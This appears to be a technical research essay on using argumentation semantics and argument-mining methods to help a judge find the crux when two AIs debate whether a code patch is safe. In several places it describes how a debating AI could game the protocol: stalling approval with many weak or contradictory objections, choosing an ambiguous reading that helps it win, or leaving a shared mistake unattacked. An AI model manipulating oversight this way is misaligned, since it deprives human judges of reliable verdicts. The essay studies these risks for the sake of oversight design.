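The number of preferred labellings depends on how many disputes the AIs started, so "one labelling in four" doesn't mean the patch has a 25% chance of being safe. If the critic raised a third objection, however silly, and the supporter denied it, there would be eight preferred labellings, and (a) would still be "in" in only one of them.

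### Caution and decisiveness

The grounded labelling suits oversight because it never accepts a claim by picking a side in an open dispute. *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (2025) describes it as what a maximally sceptical reasoner should accept. A judge who merges a patch only when the grounded labelling accepts it will merge nothing that still faces an undefeated objection. But this also makes stalling easy. An AI can keep a patch undecided by contradicting one supporting claim after another, because a mutual attack is enough to leave a claim undecided.

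A judge who uses preferred labellings has to choose between two standards. An argument is sceptically accepted if it is labelled "in" in all of them, and credulously accepted if it is labelled "in" in at least one. Credulous acceptance is much too weak for approving anything, because it means only that somebody could hold the position without contradiction. Both "the patch is safe" and "the patch is dangerous" meet that standard.

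Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics can still accept arguments that the grounded labelling leaves undecided. Suppose a test crashed after the patch. One AI blames a faulty disk, the other blames the network, and each explanation attacks the other. Both also attack the argument that the patch caused the crash, which is the only objection to merging. The grounded labelling leaves all of these arguments undecided, including the argument for merging. But there are two preferred labellings, one for each explanation, and both accept the argument for merging. If one of the two explanations must be right, the disagreement about the disk isn't a crux, and a judge who relied on the grounded labelling would waste time checking disk logs. However, both explanations could be wrong, which is a reason to leave the merge undecided, as the grounded labelling does.

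Loops with an odd number of arguments cause a different problem. For example, a profiler's data may suggest that the logger is faulty, the logger's data that the test harness is faulty, and the harness's results that the profiler is faulty. Only one complete labelling exists, and it leaves all three arguments undecided. A loop of two or four tools would have two preferred labellings to compare. According to Baroni and colleagues, the philosopher John Pollock objected to this unequal treatment of odd and even loops in 2001. It could mislead a judge who looks only for differences between preferred labellings, because the three-tool loop has just one, even though it settles nothing. The judge also has to look for arguments that stay undecided.

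Some later semantics treat odd and even loops alike. One of them, CF2, would give three alternatives here, with one trusted tool in each. To do this it gives up admissibility, so it can accept an argument that nothing defends. Stage semantics, another of them, can even reject an argument that has no attackers, which Baroni and colleagues find hard to justify.

Stable semantics is the most decisive of Dung's four and the most fragile. The three tools have no stable labelling. A single argument that attacks itself, and that nothing else attacks, removes every stable labelling of the whole graph, including parts it isn't connected to. A program that checks whether every stable labelling labels a claim "in" would then return yes for every claim, because there are no labellings to contradict it. Any system that uses stable semantics therefore has to check first that a stable labelling exists.

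A graph can represent a dispute correctly and still have no stable labelling. Dung describes a matchmaking problem in which a man and a woman love each other while three other people form a love triangle. No arrangement of the three will last, because someone always prefers to leave. The framework has no stable extension, but it has one preferred extension, which contains the couple. Dung concludes that the framework represents the situation correctly and that the difficulty lies in the situation.

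It seems best to use two rules together for crux-finding. The grounded labelling can test whether the dispute is over, and the preferred labellings can show where to look next. The two rules need quite different amounts of computation, which may determine which to use for large graphs.

### What an undecided result can mean

An undecided claim is a reason to investigate, but "undecided" covers several situations. He and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Natural Language*, separate some of them. Their system, LARA, is a formal language in which AI research agents write down claims, evidence and objections so that a program can check them. The program computes the grounded labelling and gives each claim one of four statuses:

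- Justified, if at least one complete argument for the claim is in.
- Contested, if none is in but at least one is undecided.
- Defeated, if there are complete arguments for it and all are out.
- Gap, if there is no complete argument for it.

The last status has no counterpart among the three labels, because a framework contains only the arguments that somebody made. In LARA, certain patterns of inference come with mandatory questions. An argument from a controlled experiment, for example, must address randomization, sample size and whether the result holds elsewhere. In He and Liu's running example, researchers claim in a paper that a new method improves accuracy. Without evidence that the result generalises, the claim is a gap. Once they add that evidence, the argument is complete, so an earlier failed experiment can attack it and the claim becomes defeated. A judge would ask for the missing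 evidence when the claim is a gap, and examine the failed experiment when it is defeated.

*Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system that reports an undecided result to its user instead of forcing a choice. Three agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, record the same events with different goals: client relations, risk and finance. When the user asks a question, each agent proposes an answer and may attack the others' answers as misleading for that question. A program then computes the grounded extension.

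The agents were given eight events from dealings with a fictional client, including a 15% discount, and asked four questions. On the company's current risk exposure, the risk agent attacked both others and neither attacked it, so only its answer stood. On whether to offer similar terms to the client's subsidiary, the risk and finance answers survived together. On how to prepare for a quarterly review, each agent attacked both others. These six attacks left the grounded extension empty, with three preferred extensions of one answer each. The system then presented all three recommendations: repair the relationship, fix compliance, and recover the profit margin. It explained that it could not choose without knowing the team's priority.

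This shows that the mechanism works on a small example. Sadowski and Chudziak did not compare it with an alternative or run a user study, and they do not claim that it improves decisions. They also say that with only three agents a simpler rule would often give the same results. The quarterly review points to a further difficulty for crux-finding, because the agents disagreed about what the company should value, and reading a file would not resolve that. In the patch dispute, the loop between (c) and (d) concerns a fact about the code. Both disagreements appear as mutual attacks with the same labels, so somebody has to read the arguments to tell whether a disagreement is about values or facts.

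### Supports, preferences and strengths

A framework that contains only arguments and attacks doesn't record whether two arguments rely on the same log file, so discrediting the file for one doesn't affect the other. It also doesn't record favourable evidence, except where that evidence attacks an objection. Baroni and colleagues warn against treating abstract argumentation as self-sufficient. Somebody has to construct the graph beforehand and turn accepted arguments back into conclusions afterwards.

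ASPIC+, a framework associated with Sanjay Modgil and Henry Prakken, restores the internal structure of arguments. Its arguments link premises to conclusions through strict rules, whose conclusions must follow, and defeasible rules, whose conclusions normally follow but may fail. Suppose the supporter argues that the code takes the lock on its first line and therefore holds it throughout. The critic can undermine the premise by showing that the file is out of date, undercut the inference by pointing to an error handler that releases the lock, or rebut the conclusion with a trace that shows two processes writing at once. The judge can use these labels to see what to check, and they correspond roughly to the pragma-dialectical distinction between an argument's content and its force. An attack on one part of an argument also counts against every larger argument that contains that part.

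He and Liu, whose system borrows these kinds of attack, note that two contradictory claims can both count as justified if they conflict only through strict inferences, which nobody may attack. LARA avoids this by not allowing strict inferences to any claim that another claim could contradict.

Preferences turn mutual attacks into one-way attacks. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) describes a system that gives each piece of retrieved evidence a credibility score. When two pieces conflict, only the more credible one attacks. One test question asked whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. The headline of one report said it had, but the text said that vomiting had caused the tear. The text scored 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text defeated the headline. A language model answered correctly when given these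 scores and labels, but incorrectly when given only the passages.

Scoring of this kind removes every loop, and therefore every undecided label. If a scoring model preferred (c) to (d) and (f) to (e), the patch would be safe in the only remaining labelling, even though no one had read the code. The method also records no attack between conflicting items with equal scores, so the grounded extension can accept both. This hides the conflicts that a judge looking for the crux most needs to see.

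Quantitative bipolar frameworks go further and replace labels with numbers. They add a support relation and give each argument a base strength *β* between 0 and 1. Under DF-QuAD, a common rule for combining the numbers, let *p* be the product of (1 − strength) over an argument's attackers and *q* the same product over its supporters, with an empty product equal to 1. The final strength is

- *β* × (1 − (*q* − *p*)) if *p* is less than *q*, and
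- *β* + (1 − *β*) × (*p* − *q*) otherwise.

If the claim that the patch is safe has a base strength of 0.5, and its two objections have strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, then *p* = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, *q* = 1, and the claim's strength falls to 0.1. Adding a supporting argument of strength 0.8, such as that the existing tests pass, lowers *q* to 0.2 and returns the claim to 0.5, the usual threshold for answering yes. This happens even though the tests may have nothing to do with the retry path and the data-loss objection is as strong as before. Numerical strengths suit disputes in which many weak considerations add up, but they are a poor fit for the patch dispute, where one sound objection should be enough to reject the claim.

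Han and colleagues tested both approaches with language models on 2,186 questions drawn from six collections of debates and discussions. Their quantitative method was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 75.4% for grounded labels on the same arguments and 74.4% for a language model that only read the debate. Much of the advantage came from setting the main claim's starting score to another model's estimate, since accuracy fell to 74.8% when the score started at 0.5. An earlier quantitative method, ArgLLM, was right about 65% of the time. Most of the questions are about who won a debate or whether somebody changed their mind, so a method could do well by predicting persuasion. These results therefore don't support choosing a quantitative method for a judge who wants to know which side is right.

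### Surviving attacks and being true

The most serious objection to using any of these semantics for oversight is that they measure only whether an argument survived the attacks that somebody actually made. In Dung's example, the first speaker wins by calling the other government terrorist, and nothing in the theory checks whether that is true. In the test of Rashomon Memory, no agent attacked another over whether the discount had been a good decision, so the program accepted all three assessments. That result doesn't show whether the discount was wise. Two AIs that share a mistake will leave it unattacked, and every semantics described here except stage semantics always accepts an argument that has no attackers.

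A single new attack can also make an accepted argument fail, and deleting an attack can make a defeated argument accepted again. He and Liu worry about the second case, in which a reviewer excludes a doubtful measurement and so revives a claim that the measurement was defeating. Their program flags such claims instead of reporting them as justified. They also say that a claim's status does not establish that it is true.

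However, a judge can use the labels to decide what to check, rather than treat them as a verdict. In the patch dispute, the nine labellings don't show whether the code releases the lock, but they do show that a judge who finds out may not need to check anything else. The judge then adds what they found in the code to the graph, which changes the labels.

This seems right but incomplete. One result from Han and colleagues fits it, although they weren't testing the idea. On a set of questions with conflicting web evidence, a language model that saw only the passages was right 78.2% of the time. Adding both the grounded labels and the credibility scores raised this to 80.3%, but adding the labels alone lowered it to 76.7%, so the labels were little use as evidence by themselves. Nobody in these studies gave a judge the labels as a guide to what to check, which is the use that matters here.

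The reply also applies only to disputed claims. A judge who followed the labels would never check the out-of-date documentation that both AIs trusted. A judge who has time should therefore also check some unattacked arguments, particularly those whose removal would change the verdict.

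## Recording the exchange as a graph of arguments and attacks

Every semantics takes the graph as given. If the graph leaves out an attack, a program will compute labels that are correct for the graph but describe a different dispute from the one the AIs had. Somebody first has to turn what the AIs wrote into arguments and attacks, which researchers call argument mining. One design extracts the graph from a finished transcript, and another makes the AIs declare each attack as they argue.

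### From transcript to graph

Hautli-Janisz, Schad and Reed (2022), in *Disagreement space in argument analysis*, describe how trained people do the job. Their material was 30 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which a panel answers questions from the public. The analysts worked in four steps:

1. They cut the transcript into excerpts of 150 to 250 words, and each excerpt into five to thirty units with one function each.
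2. They restated each unit so that it made sense alone. "They feel let down" became "people feel let down".
3. They marked whether one unit gave a reason for another, conflicted with it or rephrased it.
4. A second analyst reviewed the result.

Of the 10,818 relations they recorded, 42.6% were rephrasings and only 9.4% were conflicts. A graph for finding cruxes has to merge the rephrasings, because a duplicate can change the verdict. In the patch dispute, four arguments remain after the critic's concession about the public function: the patch is safe (a), overlapping writes can lose data (b), the code holds the lock throughout (c), and the code releases it on the retry path (d). The supporter might also say that access is "serialized from start to finish", and the program might store this as a separate argument against (b). If the program then records (d) as an attack on (c) alone, nothing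 attacks the duplicate, so it defeats (b) and (a) is accepted whatever the judge finds on the retry path.

Merging statements with different meanings also causes errors. The critic may agree that the code takes the lock at the start. If the program merges that remark with the claim that the code holds the lock throughout, the graph will wrongly show the critic conceding the point in dispute.

Each argument also needs links to its speaker, the source passage and, for a factual claim, the evidence behind it. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores such links. The node types in its graph come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument and include claims, grounds (the evidence), warrants (the assumptions that connect evidence to a claim) and rebuttals. Each node records its text, type and origin, and whether a user has confirmed, questioned or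 rejected it. The graph extracted from the documents never changes, so an extraction error stays on record where someone can find it later. Users work on a second layer, where a language model can propose additions but only a person can accept them.

In one of Vink and colleagues' scenarios, a researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer immunotherapy helps patients. The system finds sixteen items in favour and four against, but the source links show that twelve of the sixteen come from four studies in mice. The claim depends on the assumption that results in mice carry over to people, which the system marks as inferred because none of the six papers states it. A dispute about the drug could easily depend on that assumption, and a judge who only counted arguments would miss it. The team showed the system to four professionals in guided sessions of about an hour and did not compare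 it with other tools.

### How well models extract attacks

The hardest step is deciding whether one claim attacks another, supports it or does neither. Researchers usually score this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported relations that are correct with the share of real relations that the system finds. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) cites a score of 0.747 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained for this kind of task. Scores drop when a system must also find the claims. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), this extra step lowered the F1 for detecting which claims are linked from about 0.52 to 0.21 on one test set.

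People find the task difficult too. For *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), three coders who knew European Union politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament. Their agreement ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) lists three mistakes that earlier evaluations found models make: their labels change with the wording of the prompt, they miss implicit criticism, and they attach arguments to the wrong target. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) reports that a prompted model often relied on shared words. Nearly 18% of the attacks it found were by speakers on their own arguments. Using the model's numerical confidence in each label, instead of its stated answer, reduced that share to about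 7%.

Test scores probably overstate how well these systems work on real disputes, which contain far more unrelated pairs. In the test set for *The Argument is the Explanation*, about a fifth of the pairs are attacks. A dispute with 100 claims has 9,900 ordered pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. A program that wrongly marked 1% of the unrelated pairs as attacks would add nearly a hundred false arrows to the graph.

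In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can work out the structure of a whole debate. They used the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men* and 19 debates from Debatepedia, an online collection of arguments for and against. They gave four models the arguments as a numbered list, without the arrows between them, and asked the models to rank the arguments by strength. They then compared each ranking with one that a quantitative semantics computed from the true graph. With plain instructions, the average correlation was 0.11 on both collections, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, it rose to 0.46 on Debatepedia and 0.35 on the play.

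The models also tried to list the arrows. In the shortest act, which has 11 arguments, a single worked example brought F1 to 0.71. At that score, about a third of the arrows they listed were wrong, and they missed nearly a quarter of the real ones. F1 was 0.56 in the act with 39 arguments and 0.51 in the act with 33.

Sanayei and colleagues then shuffled the arguments without changing the graph. The correlation for Llama 3 70B, using worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on Debatepedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model apparently relied on the order of the conversation. All four models date from 2024, and larger models did better in the same study, so current ones would probably score higher. But none of the graphs contained a loop, so the test did not cover mutual attacks like the one between (c) and (d).

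### What one missed attack does

The correct graph of the reduced patch dispute has four attacks and leaves (a) undecided until the judge checks the lock. The table shows what happens if the program misses one attack.

| Missing attack | Label of (a) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (c) on (b) | out | Nothing attacks the data-loss objection. |
| (c) on (d) | out | Nothing attacks the claim that the code releases the lock. |
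| (d) on (c) | in | Nothing attacks the claim that the code holds the lock. |
| (b) on (a) | in | Nothing attacks the claim that the patch is safe. |

Leaving out any one of the four arrows settles the verdict, even though nobody has read the code. Two of these omissions lead to the patch being rejected, and two lead to it being approved. If a model missed each arrow about a quarter of the time, and its misses were independent, it would recover all four only about one time in three.

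The missing attack of (c) on (b) is the most likely of these. The claims about the lock contradict each other and share most of their words. But a supporter who writes "the code holds the lock throughout" may never mention overlapping writes, so a program needs information about what locks do to detect that the remark answers the objection. Without that arrow, nothing attacks (b), and (a) is out. The judge can also no longer find the crux in the graph, because (a) stays out whether or not the code releases the lock. A program searching this graph would report that the lock doesn't matter. Restoring the arguments about the public function would not help, since (a) would still be out in all nine complete labellings.

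### Making the AIs declare their attacks

The supporter offered the lock as an answer to the data-loss objection, so it can identify that objection as the lock's target. If the rules require each AI to name the target of every attack, nobody has to guess where the arrows go. The supporter also has a good reason to include the arrow from the lock to the objection, because its case fails without it.

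He and Liu's formal language LARA works this way. Each attack must name the exact part of the argument that it targets. A failed experiment in the record does not count as an attack until somebody declares it as one. The checker rejects an attack on a part that the rules do not allow it to target. It also rejects the whole program if two complete arguments reach conclusions that the rules list as contraries and no declared attack covers the conflict.

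He and Liu switched off some of these checks and reran 655 test inputs. Without the search for missing attacks, the checker accepted five faulty programs that it had previously rejected. When they also stopped checking the targets of attacks, it accepted another 32. They planted these faults themselves, so the test shows that the checks catch such mistakes but not how often real users would make them.

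The search would certainly find a missing attack between (c) and (d) if the rules list the two claims as contraries. It would find a missing attack from (c) on (b) only if the critic had stated as a premise that two processes can write at once, and the supporter had concluded that they cannot.

LARA can also distinguish a real conflict from two claims about different settings. He and Liu encoded pairs of findings about pruning, a way of shrinking neural networks. In one pair, the findings conflicted over which of two methods was more accurate on the same model and task, so they attacked each other and both came out contested. In another pair, one finding concerned a BERT model and the other a Llama model on a different benchmark. The checker recorded no attack, left both findings justified, and listed measuring both methods in a shared setting as an open question.

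The same thing could happen with the patch. If the supporter read the latest version of the code and the critic read the one before, (c) and (d) could both be true. Requiring the AIs to name the version with each claim would expose this before the judge considered it. However, the checker only compares the labels it receives. It can't verify that a formal claim matches the sentence it stands for, or that a setting describes the experiment correctly. He and Liu encoded these pairs by hand and have not yet tested how well language models write LARA programs.

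When AIs declare their own attacks, one can stall by declaring attacks that do not hold. Someone must therefore check each declared attack, but that is much less work than checking every pair of claims. It is still useful to have a model extract attacks from the transcript, since it may notice one that neither AI declared. He and Liu found only three usable attacks among 60 claims from research records, which suggests why a record needs an opponent, though they could not tell whether the researchers had omitted objections or the encoding had lost them.

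### Where graphs helped and hurt decisions

Han and colleagues' November 2026 evaluation gives some indirect evidence about the two designs. ArgLLM, the older quantitative method, has a model invent arguments for and against a claim. Their method for debates has the model argue from each speaker's standpoint, using that speaker's statements, and name the target of each argument. When both methods used the same neutral starting score and way of scoring arguments, theirs was right 72.4% of the time and ArgLLM 64.6%. Keeping the graph close to what the speakers said probably explains much of the difference. However, neither method extracts a graph from a transcript, and the speakers were simulated.

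The benefit of using a graph varied a great deal by task. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct for a language model alone, an older graph method (ArgLLM for debates, ArgRAG for fact-checking) and the methods that Han and colleagues designed. The fact-checking results in all three columns are for ten retrieved passages.

| Task | Model alone | Older graph method | New graph method |
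|---|---|---|---|
| Who won a Chinese-language debate | 58.3 | 51.7 | 67.9 |
| Who won a US Supreme Court case | 77.0 | 65.2 | 81.0 |
| How a Wikipedia deletion discussion ended | 97.4 | 83.6 | 97.8 |
| Fact-checking with conflicting web pages | 78.2 | 68.7 | 80.3 |
| Fact-checking on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims | 78.0 | 62.3 | 77.9 |
| Fact-checking on DeepFact-Bench, a set of research claims | 83.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 |

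The older methods did worse than the model alone on every task in the table. The new ones helped most with debates and slightly hurt two of the fact-checking tasks. One reason is that many questions had no conflict for the graph to resolve. The grounded labelling accepted every passage in 73% of the questions with conflicting web pages, 82% of the AVeriTeC questions and 93.5% of the DeepFact-Bench questions, so the labels gave the model no useful information in those cases. On the questions with conflicting pages, the gain over a model built to score fixed answers was 8.5 points when the labelling excluded a passage and 2.5 points when it did not. A graph seems worth building mainly where the parties disagree, as they do in any dispute that needs a crux.

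Accuracy also depended on what produced the verdict. When a program computed it from the graph, the new method was right in 78.4% of the debates. When a language model made the decision using the same graph and scores, it was right in 75.1%.

### Finding and repairing errors

Many systems ask another language model to review the graph. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, measured how reliable this is. They took 112 human-made graphs of short texts and made faulty copies, each with one fault: a missing field, a duplicate identifier, a reference to something that did not exist, or a loop of support. They showed the 404 faulty graphs and the 112 originals to Gemini 3.7 Flash three times each.

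For each kind of fault, the model flagged at least 96% of cases in at least one of its three readings. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict changed between identical requests on 6.2% of the correct graphs. It made some of these objections because it mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it. An ordinary program found every planted fault in about a millisecond per graph and raised no false alarms.

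Bąba and Chudziak conclude that exact checks that take little compute should come first. One program would check the graph's form and confirm that each statement's text occurs in the source. Another would compute the labels and flag the graph if its main claim came out defeated or undecided. A language model would then compare the graph with the text. Models would debate the uncertain cases, and a person would handle whatever remained. Bąba and Chudziak have not yet built the label check. Their graphs had at most ten nodes, and they did not test for missing attacks, which the check of the graph's form would not catch.

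The proposed flag also works badly for finding cruxes. In the patch dispute, it would catch the two omissions that lead to the patch being rejected and miss the two that lead to its approval. It would also flag the correct graph, where (a) is undecided. A more useful flag would mark any point that the graph settles, in either direction, while both AIs still dispute it. The verdict may be right, but somebody should check the arrows behind it before accepting it.

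Other errors appear when the program records the same exchange twice. Two independent extractions may differ on an arrow, or the verdict may change when someone rewords or reorders the transcript without changing its meaning. The rewording test needs a baseline for how often the verdict changes when the transcript stays the same, since Bąba and Chudziak's reviewer sometimes gave different answers for identical input. An attack by an AI on its own argument is also suspicious, though it could be a concession.

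Once a program has found a doubtful arrow, the simplest repair is to ask the AIs about it. The supporter can confirm that it offered (c) as an answer to (b), and the critic can say whether it accepts that (c), if true, would defeat (b). If the critic doesn't accept this, the two AIs disagree about an inference about locks, and the judge may have to check that inference instead of the code.

### Graphs with no single correct form

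Two analysts can graph the same exchange differently without either making an error. Hautli-Janisz and colleagues had a second analyst independently annotate 67 of their excerpts, and a senior analyst classified the 1,402 differences. Of these, 65% were errors against the written guidelines, 20% came from vague language, and 15% came from passages with two distinct and equally valid readings. In one such passage, the politician Andy Burnham said that Covid cases were high but were not turning into hospital admissions, and ended with "So creeping up". One analyst took this to refer to deaths and the other to cases.

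Many of the errors, such as leaving "I think" in a restated claim, were harmless for crux-finding. Errors in the relations between claims matter more. The senior analyst counted 355 of these, plus 146 cases in which both structures were valid. 85% of the graphs contained at least one such case. The analysts were the best 38 of more than 60 people who had taken a 15-hour course, so better training alone is unlikely to remove the problem.

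Lindahl (2024), in *Disagreement in Argumentation Annotation*, attributes less of the disagreement to mistakes. She studied Swedish political tweets and forum threads, whose annotators chose where each passage began and ended. Three of them marked the same words in a post about whether a three-year-old should be grateful to a parent. One summarised the argument as the child having nothing to be grateful for, and another as the child being too young to understand. When one annotator marked an argument that the others had missed, they often agreed with it after discussion. A majority vote would have deleted those arguments, so it is a poor way to decide which attacks to keep.

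A program can instead keep each plausible graph and compute the labels for all of them. If every graph gives the same crux, the judge can ignore the ambiguity; otherwise it has to be resolved first. Suppose the critic writes "it isn't safe on the retry path". If "it" means the lock, the remark attacks (c), and the lock is the crux. If "it" means the patch, the remark attacks (a) directly, and (a) is labelled out until somebody answers the remark.

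A judge can ask an AI what it meant, which nobody could do with the *Question Time* panel. The judge should ask before computing any labels, because an AI that knows which reading would help it win has a reason to choose that one.

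## Finding the fewest claims that settle the dispute

Even with a reliable graph, a judge has to decide what to check first. Checking every argument in the patch dispute would waste effort, because some findings make other checks unnecessary. The examples below use the full six-argument graph from before the critic conceded that the removed function was never public.

### Critical sets and issues

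In the nine labellings of the patch dispute, the labels of (b), (c) and (d) change together, and so do those of (e) and (f). The labels of two claims are therefore enough to work out all six: (c), that the code holds the lock throughout, and (f), that the function was never public. So {c, f} is a critical set, a concept the logician Dov Gabbay introduced in 2009.

Booth and colleagues define the term as follows. A set of arguments *X* is critical if, for any two complete labellings *L*₁ and *L*₂ of the graph,

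*L*₁(*x*) = *L*₂(*x*) for every *x* in *X* implies *L*₁ = *L*₂.

A critical set is minimal if it contains no smaller critical set. Every graph has at least one critical set, since the set of all its arguments is critical.

They also define when two arguments belong to the same issue. Arguments *x* and *y* do so if at least one of these conditions holds:

- *L*(*x*) = *L*(*y*) in every complete labelling *L*.
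- In every complete labelling *L*, *L*(*x*) is in exactly when *L*(*y*) is out, and *L*(*x*) is out exactly when *L*(*y*) is in.

The patch dispute has three issues: {a}, {b, c, d} and {e, f}. Argument (a), the claim that the patch is safe, is a separate issue because its label depends on both of the others. Booth and colleagues proved that taking one argument from each issue always gives a critical set, but not always a minimal one. For example, {a, c, f} is critical, but (a) is redundant. The patch dispute has six minimal critical sets, each with one argument from {b, c, d} and one from {e, f}.

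Counting issues measures the size of a dispute better than counting arguments. If two AIs give opposite labels to (b), (c) and (d), they disagree about three arguments but only one question. Booth, Caminada and colleagues make a similar point about juries in *Complexity Properties of Critical Sets of Arguments*. Jurors who agree on the labels of a critical set also agree on all the other arguments.

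A set can meet this definition without helping the judge. Once the critic concedes (f), the four remaining arguments form a single issue, and each of them is a critical set by itself. Since {a} is one of these sets, a program could correctly but unhelpfully tell the judge to settle the dispute by finding out whether the patch is safe. The loop of three tools that each cast doubt on the next has only one complete labelling, so even the empty set is critical, and a program that looked only for critical sets would find nothing to check there.

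### The cheapest claim in each issue

In this theory, (b), (c) and (d) are interchangeable, because the label of any one of them determines the labels of the other two. But a judge may need much more time to check one than another. The table lists a way to check each argument and how long it would take, with times invented for illustration.

| Argument | How to check it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| (b) Overlapping writes can lose data. | Run a stress test on the patched program. | 1 day |
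| (c) The code holds the lock throughout. | Read every path through the code. | 2 hours |
| (d) The code releases the lock on the retry path. | Read one branch of one function. | 10 minutes |
| (e) The patch removes a public function. | Search other people's programs for calls to it. | Half a day |
| (f) The function was never public. | Look it up in the documentation. | 2 minutes |

All six minimal critical sets have two members, so their size gives no reason to prefer one. But checking {d, f} takes twelve minutes, while checking {b, e} takes a day and a half. A program that looks for cruxes therefore needs an estimate of the time and effort each check takes, which Booth and colleagues' definitions do not include. The estimate also depends on the judge. Someone who cannot read code might prefer the stress test, which a computer can run overnight.

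The check that takes the least effort may also give weaker evidence. Suppose the judge reads the retry path and finds that the code keeps the lock there. This refutes (d), and the program then accepts (c), since nothing else attacks it. Yet the code might release the lock somewhere that neither AI mentioned. A stress test might reveal that, though a test that loses no data doesn't prove that data loss is impossible.

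The judge should therefore choose the member of each issue that is easiest to check, among those with an acceptable error rate. If approving a bad patch would do a lot of damage, it could be worth checking two members of the same issue. The second check can reveal an error in the graph, which implies that the two results will agree. For example, if the code keeps the lock on the retry path and the stress test still loses data, the graph is missing an argument.

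### Settling only the verdict

A critical set settles every label in the graph, but the judge needs only the label of (a). A judge who has confirmed the data-loss objection can therefore skip the question of the public function. If the two objections are independent and each has an even chance of being right, the judge makes ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 checks on average, rather than 2.

A safe patch always takes two checks here, more than this average, because one sound objection is enough to reject a patch but the judge has to refute every objection before approving it. With *n* independent objections, each with an even chance of being right, the expected number of checks is 2 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ), which stays below two however many objections there are. But if a critic raises ten objections that each have only a 10% chance of being right, the expected number rises to about 6.5, and approving the patch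 takes all ten checks. A critic can therefore slow approval by raising many weak objections. The rule that each party must defend its claims on request gives some protection against this.

The order of the checks matters too. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the first objection is right and *k*₁ the cost of checking it, and define *p*₂ and *k*₂ similarly for the second. The expected cost is

- *k*₁ + (1 − *p*₁) × *k*₂ if the judge starts with the first objection, and
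- *k*₂ + (1 − *p*₂) × *k*₁ if the judge starts with the second.

To save time on average, the judge should start with the objection that has the best chance of being right per minute of checking, which is the first when *p*₁/*k*₁ is greater than *p*₂/*k*₂. If each objection has an even chance of being right, the times in the table give an average of 2 + ½ × 10 = 7 minutes for looking up the function first and 10 + ½ × 2 = 11 minutes for reading the retry path first. The judge should read the retry path first only if the objection about the lock is more than five times as likely to be right as the other. These probabilities would have to be the judge's own rough guesses, since each AI has an interest in which objection the judge investigates.

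When the aim is to settle every label, a judge who chooses each check after seeing the last result can also need fewer checks than one who follows a fixed list. In one of Booth and colleagues' examples, three arguments each give a different main cause of global warming (volcanoes, the sun or human activity), and each attacks the other two. No single argument is a critical set, because ruling out volcanoes, for example, leaves two explanations. But confirming any one explanation refutes the other two, so a judge who checks the right one first needs only one check.

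### Stability and relevance

A judge who checks claims one at a time needs to know when to stop. Odekerken, Borg and Bex (2023), in *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks*, study this problem using graphs in which some items are uncertain. An incomplete argumentation framework consists of

(*A*, *A*?, *R*, *R*?),

where *A* and *R* are the arguments and attacks that certainly exist, and *A*? and *R*? are those that may or may not. A completion decides, for every uncertain item, whether it is present or absent, and so produces an ordinary framework. An argument is stable if it has the same status in every completion. (This is unrelated to stable semantics.) Mailly and Rossit (2020), in *Stability in Abstract Argumentation*, had introduced stability for graphs of this kind. One use they had in mind was to let a negotiating program recognise when it should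 stop and accept an offer.

We can put the patch dispute in this form by making (c) and (f) uncertain and dropping the mutual attacks and (d), which only denies (c). Four attacks remain: (b) and (e) each attack (a), (c) attacks (b), and (f) attacks (e). Argument (c) counts as present if the judge confirms that the code holds the lock, and absent otherwise. None of the four completions contains a loop, so each has exactly one complete labelling. The table shows the label of (a) in each completion.

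| | (f) present | (f) absent |
|---|---|---|
| **(c) present** | in | out |
| **(c) absent** | out | out |

The claim that the patch is safe is labelled "in" for only one of the four completions. If the judge finds that (c) is absent, only the bottom row remains, where (a) is "out" in both cells. The verdict is then stable, so checking (f) can't change it.

An uncertain item is relevant if settling it can be a necessary part of reaching stability. Odekerken, Borg and Bex define this in terms of partial completions, which settle some of the uncertain items and leave others open. They prove that a simpler test is equivalent. An item is relevant if there is at least one way of settling all the other uncertain items under which the main claim's status depends on whether the item is present or absent. In the table, (c) is relevant because it decides the verdict when (f) is present, even though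 it makes no difference when (f) is absent. Relevance is thus close to a formal version of a crux, because settling a relevant item that two AIs dispute could change the verdict.

The judge can use the same test to decide when to stop. Suppose two completions give different verdicts. If a program turns the first into the second by changing one item at a time, the verdict must change at some step, and the item changed at that step is relevant. So the verdict is stable exactly when no relevant items are left. Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, prove this for the related question of whether a whole set of arguments can be accepted together.

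They also define an item as strongly relevant to a result if the judge has to settle it on every route to that result. The supporter's full position is {a, c, f}. To establish that this set stands, the judge has to confirm both (c) and (f), so both are strongly relevant. To establish that it fails, the judge only has to refute one of them, so neither is strongly relevant to that result. Approving and rejecting a patch differ in the same way.

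If a program can't determine whether one remark answers another, it can mark the attack as uncertain and test its relevance before asking the AIs about it. For example, it could mark the arrow from (c) to (b) as uncertain. That arrow no longer matters once the judge finds that (c) is absent. Xiong and Zhang give an example in which it is uncertain whether an objection attacks a set of arguments, but this doesn't need to be settled because the set certainly attacks the objection in return.

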